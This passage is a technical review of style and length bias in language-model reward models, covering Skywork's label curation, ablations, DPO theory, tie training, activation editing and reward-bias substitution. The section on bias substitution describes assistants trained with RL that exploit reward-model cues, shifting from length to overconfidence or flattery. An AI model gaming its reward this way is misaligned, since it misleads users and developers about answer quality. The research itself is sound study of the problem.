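The Skywork team gathered its pool of public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models, and language models also supplied many of the original labels. The team re-checked the labels in two stages.

Human annotators took part only in the first stage, which ran for eight rounds and covered fewer than a million pairs. For each pair, language models first described the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators then chose the better answer under strict rules. For factual questions they had to use a search engine, and for code they had a language model run the program. They spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair.

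After each round, the team tested the current reward model on these human-checked pairs. For each pair the model ranked wrongly, they retrieved the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it ranked correctly, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave the correct ranking. They therefore retrieved only one when the model was confident. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team then trained the next reward model on the labelled pairs.

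In the second stage, two reward models did most of the filtering of the remaining tens of millions of pairs. One was the best model from the first stage, and the other was trained only on human-checked pairs. When the best model's preference differed from a label, language models made the decision.

The team then asked people to judge samples of the filtered labels. The judges agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When the team used its two older reward models as the filter instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

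This process might reduce reliance on style in two ways. An annotator who has run the code has less reason to mistake a long answer for a correct one, so the labels should be less biased towards length. The retrieval step also concentrates new labels on cases the reward model gets wrong. For a model that favours long answers, those are often pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

Contradictory labels may also matter. In early trials, the team found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn surface features such as text format. If half the labels favour one kind of content and half favour the other, content no longer predicts which response wins, so the model relies on features that still do. The team published no figures for this and described the finding as under-studied.

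### What the ablations measured

To find out which steps mattered, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same growing pool of pairs under different treatments. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, after the eighth and last round of the first stage.

| Treatment of the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Pairs that passed human-guided checks | 79.0 |
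| The same, plus failed pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |
| Pairs that passed checks by models alone | 74.2 |
| The same, plus failed pairs with their labels reversed | 74.5 |

Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs produced a model no better than the starting one, while adding checked pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8B model to overtake the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters.

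These scores measure general accuracy, and *RM-Bench* is just one of the benchmarks in the average. The experiment shows that unchecked data did not make the models more accurate, but not how it affected the style gap. Any conclusion about the gap relies on the pattern among the seven Skywork models, where those that were more accurate at comparing responses of the same style tended to have a smaller gap.

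The team also trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them together. The combined model averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the best single-dataset model at 69.4. The models trained on the two datasets of Chatbot Arena votes were the best at predicting other Arena votes, at 69.4% and 67.1%, but averaged only 58.4% and 55.6% on *RM-Bench*, among the lowest in the comparison. Arena voters like long answers, so a reward model that has learned this preference predicts their votes well but scores poorly on *RM-Bench*, which is designed to penalize it.

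These are again averages, so style may not be the whole explanation. Training on one 80,000-pair dataset with safety examples gave an *RM-Bench* average of 73.5%, compared with 64.4% for a similar dataset without them. The Arena datasets may contain too few safety questions.

The curated pairs also worked on other base models. A 9B reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 averaged 86.1% on *RM-Bench*, while the team's earlier 27B model from the same Gemma generation averaged 67.6%. Apart from size, the main difference between the two models was their training data.

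### The 40-million-pair model and the risk of overlap

An eighth, experimental model has the smallest style gap in the Skywork results. Like the best of the other seven, it uses the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but it was trained on extra pairs. It scored 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard, a gap of 4.1 points between Easy and Hard. The version trained on 26 million pairs had a gap of 10.5 points.

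The extra pairs came from the 14 million that the filter had discarded. The team reversed their labels, so that the answer marked as worse became the chosen one. The model therefore had both more data and data of a different kind. If the original labellers often wrongly picked the longer or better-formatted answer, reversing their labels would supply many pairs in which the plainer answer wins, and such pairs are the most useful for correcting a bias towards style. More pairs of the ordinary kind might have helped less. The team did not test the effects of the amount and kind of data separately, and did not check the reversed pairs closely because of the cost.

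Scores this high could reflect overlap between the training pairs and the test. The *RM-Bench* prompts come from well-known public sets such as AlpacaEval, MATH and XSTest, so a pool drawn from 40 public sources could easily contain copies. The team removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. It later searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five, and used a language model to separate real matches from common phrases. None of the new matches turned out to be real.

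This is a careful check, but the team ran it on its own data, and a search for shared phrases will miss a reworded question. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent reassurance. About 70% of its prompts were unpublished questions from real users, and the 8B Skywork model came first with 84.1%, so it can judge answers to questions it is unlikely to have seen. However, *RewardBench 2* has no style variants, so it can't confirm the small style gap.

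### How few biased pairs it takes

If labels determine how much style counts, a small change in the labels should change how much a reward model rewards style. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this on an 8B Llama 3 model in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and deleted every example that contained the format under study, either lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs they had constructed, in which the two answers differed only in that the preferred one had the format.

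The measure of the resulting bias was how often the model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same type. An unbiased model would prefer it half the time.

| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs have such a large effect because lists were removed from the rest of the data, so no other pair affects how much the model rewards lists. Since the two answers in each of these pairs have the same content, the model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding the list.

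The experiment is a worst case, because real datasets contain lists in both chosen and rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues also used only one model size, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a 70B model would have learned the bias more slowly.

The first row of the table does not fit well with the view that data explains everything. The model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time when its training pairs contained none. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering the data is not enough. The evidence is weak, because with 200 test pairs, 57.5% is only about two standard errors above 50%. But if a preference remains after every relevant example is removed, it would have to come from the base model, and better preference data could correct it only by including examples that oppose it.

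### Why more of the same data can leave a shortcut in place

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why collecting more preference pairs does not necessarily help. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, so the argument carries over to reward models.

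A version with two features shows how it works. Suppose the model's score is w_q × quality + w_s × style. For each training pair, subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. Write m_q and m_s for the average differences in quality and style, a and b for the averages of their squares, and c for the average of their product. As long as the score differences are small, the loss is lowest when

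a·w_q + c·w_s = 2m_q

c·w_q + b·w_s = 2m_s

and solving for the weight on style gives

w_s = 2(a·m_s − c·m_q) / (ab − c²)

If a = b = 1, c = 0.5 and m_q = 0.2, better answers tend to have richer style. The weights then depend on how much richer in style the chosen answers are than the rejected ones.

| Average style lead of chosen answers (m_s) | Weight on quality | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
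| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

In the first row, style predicts the winner better than its link with quality can explain, and the model rewards it. In the last row, chosen and rejected answers have equally rich style on average, as might happen after someone balances the dataset. The model then penalises style, because style still goes with quality, and an answer that has the style but doesn't win more often must be worse in other ways. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds pairs with the opposite style bias and runs into the same difficulty. It acknowledges that cancelling the average difference does not remove the effect of the correlation between style and content.

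All the quantities in these equations are averages over the source of the data. A larger sample from the same source gives more precise estimates of the same averages, so the weight on style converges to the same value. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They split the error on new data into a part that shrinks as the number of pairs grows and a part that does not, which arises when the relationship between style and quality differs between training and use.

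They conclude that the weight on style will almost always differ from zero if style is correlated with either winning or quality. The middle row is an important exception, where labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula and care only about quality, and the model measures quality exactly. So the theory applies when labellers care about style or the model judges quality imperfectly, which are also the two general causes of length bias.

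Model size can affect the second cause. The theory treats the model's features as fixed, but a larger model, or one with more training, may acquire better features for judging quality. This is probably why reliance on length fell with more data in *WorldPM*, even though all 15 million pairs came from the same website. The fall does not contradict the theory, but it shows that reaching the limit can take a lot of data.

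### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in style, with the winner chosen at random. Because the winner is random, a model's loss on a tie is lowest when it gives both answers the same score. In the two-feature example, ties increase b and change nothing else. Adding as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, with style differences of similar size, doubles b. In the first row of the table, that reduces the weight on style from 0.13 to 0.06 and raises the weight on quality from 0.33 to 0.37. In the last row, it reduces the penalty on style from 0.27 to 0.11.

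Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally, and recommend choosing the ties on which the scores differ most. They tested this on a 1B Llama model with two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers, which usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The model was right 68.4% of the time with 500 ties selected this way, compared with 59.3% with 500 random ties. In the other task, choosing between hotels, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

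These results come from small models and controlled tasks, in which the researchers knew which features were irrelevant. In ordinary data, someone has to decide that two answers are equally good, and style may sway that person too. A commenter raised this point under the researchers' LessWrong post about the method, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. The person who replied agreed that ties can't make a model's judgement better than the best judgement available for choosing them. Ties can still reduce the model's reliance on cues that a more careful judge would recognise as irrelevant.

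Changing the training loss without changing the data has had less effect on the style gap. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) added penalties that discourage a reward model from tracking features such as length and flattery. The correlation between score and length on *RM-Bench* fell almost to zero, but their 8B model still had 90.6% on Easy and 46.9% on Hard. That gap of 43.7 points is as wide as those of the 70B Nemotron and the older 27B Skywork model. One reason may be that they did not penalise Markdown. Another is that a correlation across many prompts can disappear while the model still prefers the richer style in head-to-head comparisons.

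### Where size and the base model still count

Larger models still have an advantage over smaller ones trained with the same recipe. Even on Skywork's curated pairs, the style gap shrank with each increase in model size.

The 16-point difference in Hard accuracy between Skywork's two 8B models suggests that the base model matters too. Malik and colleagues found that even base models from the same family can produce reward models with different strengths.

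*RewardBench 2* also trains 8B and 70B reward models from the Llama 3.1 family. The 70B model averaged 76.1% on the benchmark and the 8B model 72.8%, although the 8B model did better in three of the six categories. The 70B model's biggest lead, 88.3 against 76.4, was in Ties, a category of questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well in this category if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and gives the correct answers similar scores. A wide spread among correct answers means that something other than correctness is affecting the scores.

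This measure comes close to testing whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences, and on it curation does much less for small models. The Skywork models built on Qwen3 scored 34.0 at 0.6B, 48.7 at 1.7B, 67.4 at 4B and 72.9 at 8B. The 70B model INF-ORM scored 86.2, although the 0.6B Skywork model matched it on Hard accuracy.

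## The case that biases reverse or shift to other cues

The first two views disagree about whether size or better data does more to reduce a reward model's reliance on style. A third view is that a reward model can rely less on one cue without becoming less biased. Its preference for long answers may become a preference for short ones, or training may push the assistant towards another cue that the reward model also rewards. Most of this case comes from two 2026 papers by overlapping teams of mostly Stanford researchers.

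### Padded answers to grade-school mathematics

Fein and colleagues built their test from GSM8K's grade-school word problems because a solution can be lengthened without becoming wrong. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, checked the results, and kept one correct and one incorrect attempt. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct attempt at two to three times the length with the same final answer. The original correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

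Each reward model scored a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer, and an incorrect answer. The incorrect answer stays the same in both comparisons, so a model that ignores length should score the correct answer above it equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. Three of the five models tested come from Skywork-Reward-V2. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the Allen Institute's work on *RewardBench 2*, and DeBERTa is an older reward model that OpenAssistant released in 2023.

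| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward longer answers. It cannot tell the correct answer from the incorrect one when the two are about equally long, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that answer is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Padding the correct answer makes them choose the incorrect one more often, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy falls most of the way to chance.

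The two Qwen models share their training pairs and differ mainly in size. The larger one is more accurate on both kinds of answer, but its verbosity penalty is also larger, at 13.9 points versus 11.8 for the smaller model. Padding cuts the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 1.8 at 0.6B and 2.3 at 8B, so a ceiling effect isn't hiding an improvement. The increase is too small to call a trend, but thirteen times as many parameters did not reduce the penalty.

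On *RM-Bench*, the same increase in size reduced the style gap from 35.5 points to 21.8, but both models still favoured the richer style. The same reward model can therefore favour long, formatted answers on one test and penalise long answers on another.

### Possible causes of the penalty

Fein and colleagues blame the training data. Developers of the newer models curated their preference pairs to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect and create a bias against long answers. Overcorrection also occurs in the two-feature version of Moya and colleagues' theory, where balancing the data for style gives style a negative weight.

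Nobody has tested this account by training the same model with and without the curation. None of the Skywork team's known curation steps directly balances length. Retrieving pairs like those the model got wrong may have balanced it indirectly, but the team did not report how this step affected the balance.

Two simpler explanations are possible. A long, rambling solution may be harder to judge, which would lower accuracy even without a penalty for length. The rewrites may also contain new mistakes, since Fein and colleagues describe checking the original attempts but not the longer versions. Their attempt to repair the models helps separate these explanations from a real length penalty.

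### Removing a length direction from the activations

A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer converts these into a score. Call the activations at the end of the answer h. Fein and colleagues averaged h over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that points from concise to verbose. They then removed that direction from the activations of every new answer:

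h′ = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the activations lie along the verbose direction. The operation requires no retraining and changes the activations only along p.

If the last layer is linear, the score is w·h for some fixed weights w, and the correction subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from it. Suppose w·p is −0.5, and p·h is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The direction p then lowers the verbose answer's score by 1.5 points and the concise one's by 0.5, which puts the verbose answer at a 1-point disadvantage. The projection removes both penalties. In a model that favors length, w·p is positive, and the same operation removes a bonus. The method therefore works without anyone specifying whether the bias favors or penalizes length.

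| Reward model | Verbose accuracy before | Verbose accuracy after | Remaining difference from concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7 | 46.6 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5 | 75.9 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0 | 81.4 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2 | 75.5 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7 | 69.8 | −5.5 |

Accuracy on concise answers moved by less than a point in the four newer models. Three of them regained most of the accuracy they had lost on verbose answers, which would be hard to explain if the rewrites were wrong or too confusing to judge. These models could evidently recognise the correct answer but scored it lower because of its length. Skywork-Llama-8B recovered only about 2 of its 7.5 lost points, which was not statistically significant, so its smaller penalty may have another cause. DeBERTa fell to chance, as expected of a model that had been relying on length alone.

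Fein and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise answers by their activations, and it was almost perfect on the newer models. After they removed the most useful direction, the chance that the classifier would rank a random verbose answer above a random concise one fell to 51% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 66% for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 77% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where 50% is guessing. The smallest model seems to spread its information about length over several directions, so removing one direction repairs it less completely. This made little practical difference, since both Qwen models ended about 3 points short.

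The repair barely changed average accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. The team also tried it on hedged answers, with some success, but it did not work well for agreement with the user. They concluded that no such simple fix would remove sensitivity to model-specific phrasing.

### Whether the penalty extends to ordinary chat

School mathematics is an unusual place to look for length bias, because a problem that takes a few lines to solve gains nothing from 477 words, whereas an open question about history might. Fein and colleagues also measured how scores vary with length on other text, and the results look different.

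The table repeats the padding result next to three correlations between score and length. The two middle columns cover 64 answers to the same question or prompt, with no deliberate padding. The last column pools answers to many prompts. AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions for chat assistants.

| Reward model | Effect of padding, GSM8K (points) | Ordinary GSM8K answers | AlpacaEval answers | *RewardBench 2*, pooled |
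|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.297 | +0.168 | +0.611 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −0.024 | +0.088 | +0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −0.005 | +0.065 | +0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | +0.030 | −0.061 | +0.369 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | +0.022 | +0.134 | +0.267 |

On ordinary GSM8K answers, length has almost no effect on the newer models' scores. They penalize length only when a solution is padded well beyond its natural size. On AlpacaEval, three of the four still give somewhat higher scores to longer answers, and on *RewardBench 2* all four do, though pooled correlations also reflect differences between prompts. The newer models overcorrect on padded mathematics, but these figures don't support a general preference for short answers.

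The pattern with size is also different in the two right-hand columns, where the 8B Qwen model is closer to zero than the 0.6B one, as the first view predicts. The penalty on padding is the same for both models, and one pair of sizes is too few to settle whether scale helps.

A fix that works for mathematics can do harm elsewhere. Applying the direction learned from GSM8K to *RewardBench 2* raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation with length from 0.369 to 0.441. The team read this as a partial reversal of overcorrection, but scores on that text already rose with length, so the change could equally have strengthened an ordinary length bias. For AlpacaEval, the team computed new directions from AlpacaEval answers.

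### Reversed style gaps on RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* also contains reversals. Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, a style gap of −11.9 points, which means it does better when the right answer has the plainer style. SOLAR dates from 2023, so this pattern is not confined to the latest reward models.

A single length correction can produce a much bigger reversal. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests two existing corrections on two small reward models, the 2B GRM and the Llama-based FsfairX. The first subtracts 0.001 points per character. The second, locally weighted regression, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts the curve. Fein and colleagues found that this second correction works across pooled prompts but not within individual prompts.

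| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.2 | 33 |
| GRM, fitted curve | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 3 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 39 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 23 |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20 |

With the same default correction settings for both models, the fitted curve almost removes GRM's style gap but moves FsfairX's from 39 points to −20. FsfairX's overall average stays at 71.3% despite this change. The correction probably overshoots because the curve attributes to length every rise in score that accompanies longer responses, including any part that reflects better content or richer formatting.

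The length penalty can also overcorrect, although its effect looks mild on *RM-Bench*. Shinoda and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, as developers do when they generate preference pairs automatically. GRM's chosen answer was the longer one in 55% of pairs without correction and in 26% with the penalty. An assistant trained on the penalized pairs would learn to favor shorter answers.

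### How correcting one cue can raise another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can fail even when it reduces a bias to exactly zero. Cues such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and when a developer stops rewarding one of them, training still pushes the assistant towards anything else that raises the score.

The argument starts from a standard result about RLHF. If r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal trained assistant gives answer y to prompt x with probability

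π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Training raises the probability of every high-scoring answer, and those answers bring all their other features with them. The effect on confidence, for instance, depends on how confidence and length go together in the starting model's own answers.

Lamparth and colleagues formalize this with three features: length, confidence and true quality. The reward model adds all three with equal weight. In the starting model's answers, each feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality. Under these assumptions, removing length from the reward changes the assistant's average confidence by −ρ₁/β and its average quality by −ρ₂/β, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. The results for four starting models, with β = 1, are as follows.

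| Length with confidence (ρ₁) | Length with quality (ρ₂) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence shifts too |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Confidence shifts and quality falls |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Quality falls with no other shift |

The direction of the shift depends on ρ₁. If longer answers contain more hedging, ρ₁ is negative and the reward for length lowers confidence, so removing that reward lets confidence rise.

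The four rows have the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the starting model. No score computed on a fixed set of test answers can therefore distinguish them, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove this and include *RM-Bench* among the benchmarks their result covers. They also prove that developers can distinguish the cases by measuring quality and the other suspect cues in the assistant's own answers, with and without the correction.

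The proof shows that such cases can exist, not that they are common. It relies on the test answers differing from those of the model being trained. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that if developers draw the test answers from that model and know β, they can estimate the outcome by reweighting those answers, though the estimate is unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

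### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for the effect in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions (TriviaQA) that required a short answer and a stated probability of being right.

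| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Trivia accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The length penalty shortened the answers without changing multiple-choice accuracy. At λ = 8, the assistant also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. None of this happened without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause it. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimization pressure shifted from length to confidence. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty also discourages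 hedging.

However, the shift in confidence is small. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lost accuracy. A penalty that only damaged the assistant's short answers would produce much the same result, and the team did not directly test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence. Results also varied across seeds, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for trivia accuracy at λ = 8.

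Skywork-Llama-8B has only a weak preference for length. Training against it without a penalty lengthened answers by just 12 tokens, and with the penalty at λ = 8, answers became shorter than they were before training. The experiment therefore tests the effect of pushing length below its natural level, which is a harsher test than removing a strong bias.

Other evidence suggests that cues are linked in this way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty might encourage flattery. In the GRPO runs, though, the assistants did not become significantly more likely to abandon correct answers when a user pushed back, so a link between two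 cues does not guarantee that training will exploit it.

The same reward model also has other cues to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), who rewrote answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language model judged to be faults, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. Higher benchmark scores don't prevent every bias either. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that higher-scoring models avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but not gender stereotypes.

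Few researchers check whether corrections have this side effect, so its frequency is unknown. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another twelve reported better results after training but did not track a stated list of other cues, and the rest did not measure quality after training.

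### Correcting several cues at once

If suppressing one cue strengthens another, developers could try to suppress several at once. Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, does this for five cues: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt.

CIRM identifies the neurons that track each cue by running 500 benchmark examples through a reward model and measuring how strongly each neuron's activation rises or falls with the cue. It selects the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations for each cue, and the number selected is tuned. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces those neurons' activations with their median values, so that two answers are compared roughly as if they had the same length, formatting and other cues. CIRM edits 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and under 0.1% in FsfairX. Most neurons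 that track the cues are in the early layers, which suggests that the models detect these cues before they process the text much more deeply.

CIRM seems to avoid side effects better than corrections for length alone. Shinoda and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 on preference pairs labelled by GRM and counted exclamation marks in its answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The average per answer was 0.50 with uncorrected labels, 0.66 with the length penalty, 0.62 with the fitted curve and 0.49 with CIRM. The increases under the two length corrections are a small case of a bias moving from one cue to another. They did not occur with FsfairX, and because MT-Bench has only 80 questions, the difference for GRM is a couple of dozen exclamation marks at most.

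The labels were also useful for training. Llama 3 trained on pairs labelled by GRM had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval of 37.5% without CIRM and 41.9% with it, compared with 40.6% using labels from the 70B INF-ORM model. With Gemma 2, the three figures were within half a point of one another. The judge was a language model that may have similar biases.

CIRM leaves most of the original bias in place, however. On *RM-Bench*, GRM's style gap fell only from 41.0 to 38.6 points, and FsfairX's rose from 38.6 to 39.9. Its side effects may therefore be mild partly because its correction is mild. CIRM also cannot guard against cues that nobody listed. Lamparth and colleagues likewise note that correcting for several cues leaves fewer to exploit, but cues outside the list remain available.

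## Whether a smaller style gap leaves less to exploit

An assistant in training exploits the points that a reward model adds for length or formatting. The style gap and φ are based on the reward model's decisions, not on those points. A reward model that gets better at judging content makes fewer wrong decisions of every kind, so style changes fewer outcomes even if the bonus for style is as large as before.

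### A fixed bonus for style

An invented example shows how far the two can drift apart. Suppose a reward model compares a right answer with a wrong one in the same style. Call the difference between their scores the quality margin, and suppose it varies from item to item along a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation 1. A richer style adds 0.5 to the score of whichever answer has it. Then

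Easy = Φ(m + 0.5), Normal = Φ(m), Hard = Φ(m − 0.5)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. Compare a weak judge, with m = 0.25, and a strong one, with m = 1.5.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy accuracy | 77% | 98% |
| Normal accuracy | 60% | 93% |
| Hard accuracy | 40% | 84% |
| Style gap | 37 points | 14 points |
| Chance of preferring the richer of two equally good answers | 69% | 69% |

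The style gap falls by more than half, although the bonus is 0.5 in both columns. The strong judge has larger quality margins, so the bonus changes the outcome of fewer comparisons.

The last row matters most for training. When two answers are equally good, m is zero and only the bonus separates them on average, so both judges pick the richer one 69% of the time. A fixed bonus has the most influence in these comparisons. *RM-Bench* pairs a right answer with a wrong one, but training compares an assistant's own answers with each other, and many of its answers to one prompt are about equally good.

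### Skywork's figures in standard deviations

The same formulas allow a better comparison between real models. Applying the inverse of Φ to Easy and Hard accuracy and subtracting gives

Φ⁻¹(Easy) − Φ⁻¹(Hard) = (m + 0.5) − (m − 0.5) = 1

The mean margin cancels, leaving twice the bonus, measured in standard deviations of the quality margin. This difference, the standardised gap, is 1 for both judges in the example, as it should be. The table shows the standardised gap for the Skywork-V2 models, calculated for this report from the *RM-Bench* results that Liu and colleagues published.

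| Base model | Style gap (points) | Φ⁻¹(Easy) | Φ⁻¹(Hard) | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.5 | 1.30 | 0.12 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.3 | 1.48 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.2 | 1.41 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 1.40 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5 | 1.36 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.7 | 1.37 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5 | 1.88 | 1.10 | 0.78 |

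From the smallest model to the largest, the raw gap falls by 39% in the Qwen3 family and 69% in the Llama family, while the standardised gap falls by 26% and 33% respectively. So the bonus for style probably does shrink with size, but by much less than the raw figures suggest. Standardising makes the biggest difference at the last Llama step, where the raw gap more than halves but the standardised gap drops only from 0.91 to 0.78, so most of the fall in the raw gap there came from better judgement.

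The conversion also changes some comparisons between recipes. Nemotron-340B's raw gap of 24.9 points is more than twice that of the 8B Llama model, but its standardised gap is 0.72, slightly below the 8B model's 0.78. Relative to its quality margins, the 340B model rewards style no more than the 8B model does, but it judges content less accurately, with a Normal accuracy of 71.4% against 95.0%. The two 70B models from the same comparison, Llama-3.1-Nemotron and INF-ORM, have standardised gaps of 1.47 and 1.31, larger than that of any Skywork-V2 model.

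The experimental 8B model that Liu and colleagues trained on 40 million pairs, including the ones with reversed labels, has the lowest standardised gap, at 0.46. That is 40% below the gap of the same base model trained on 26 million pairs. On this measure, changing the data at a fixed model size reduced the gap more than a thirteenfold increase in parameters did. But the model's accuracies of 97.6% and 93.5% leave few errors from which to estimate the gap, and any overlap between training data and the test would matter most for this model.

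### How far to trust the conversion

The conversion assumes that quality margins follow a normal curve, that they have the same spread on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, and that one curve fits all four domains of *RM-Bench*.

Normal accuracy gives a partial check on the first two assumptions. If they held exactly, Φ⁻¹(Normal) would lie halfway between Φ⁻¹(Easy) and Φ⁻¹(Hard). For all seven models it lies slightly higher, so the halfway point underestimates Normal accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. One likely reason is that the bonus varies from item to item. Margins would then spread more widely on Easy and Hard pairs than on Normal ones, which would pull Easy and Hard accuracy towards 50%. Correcting for the extra spread raises each standardised gap by 8% to 13% but barely changes the trend, as the gaps fall by 25% and 32% instead of 26% and 33%.

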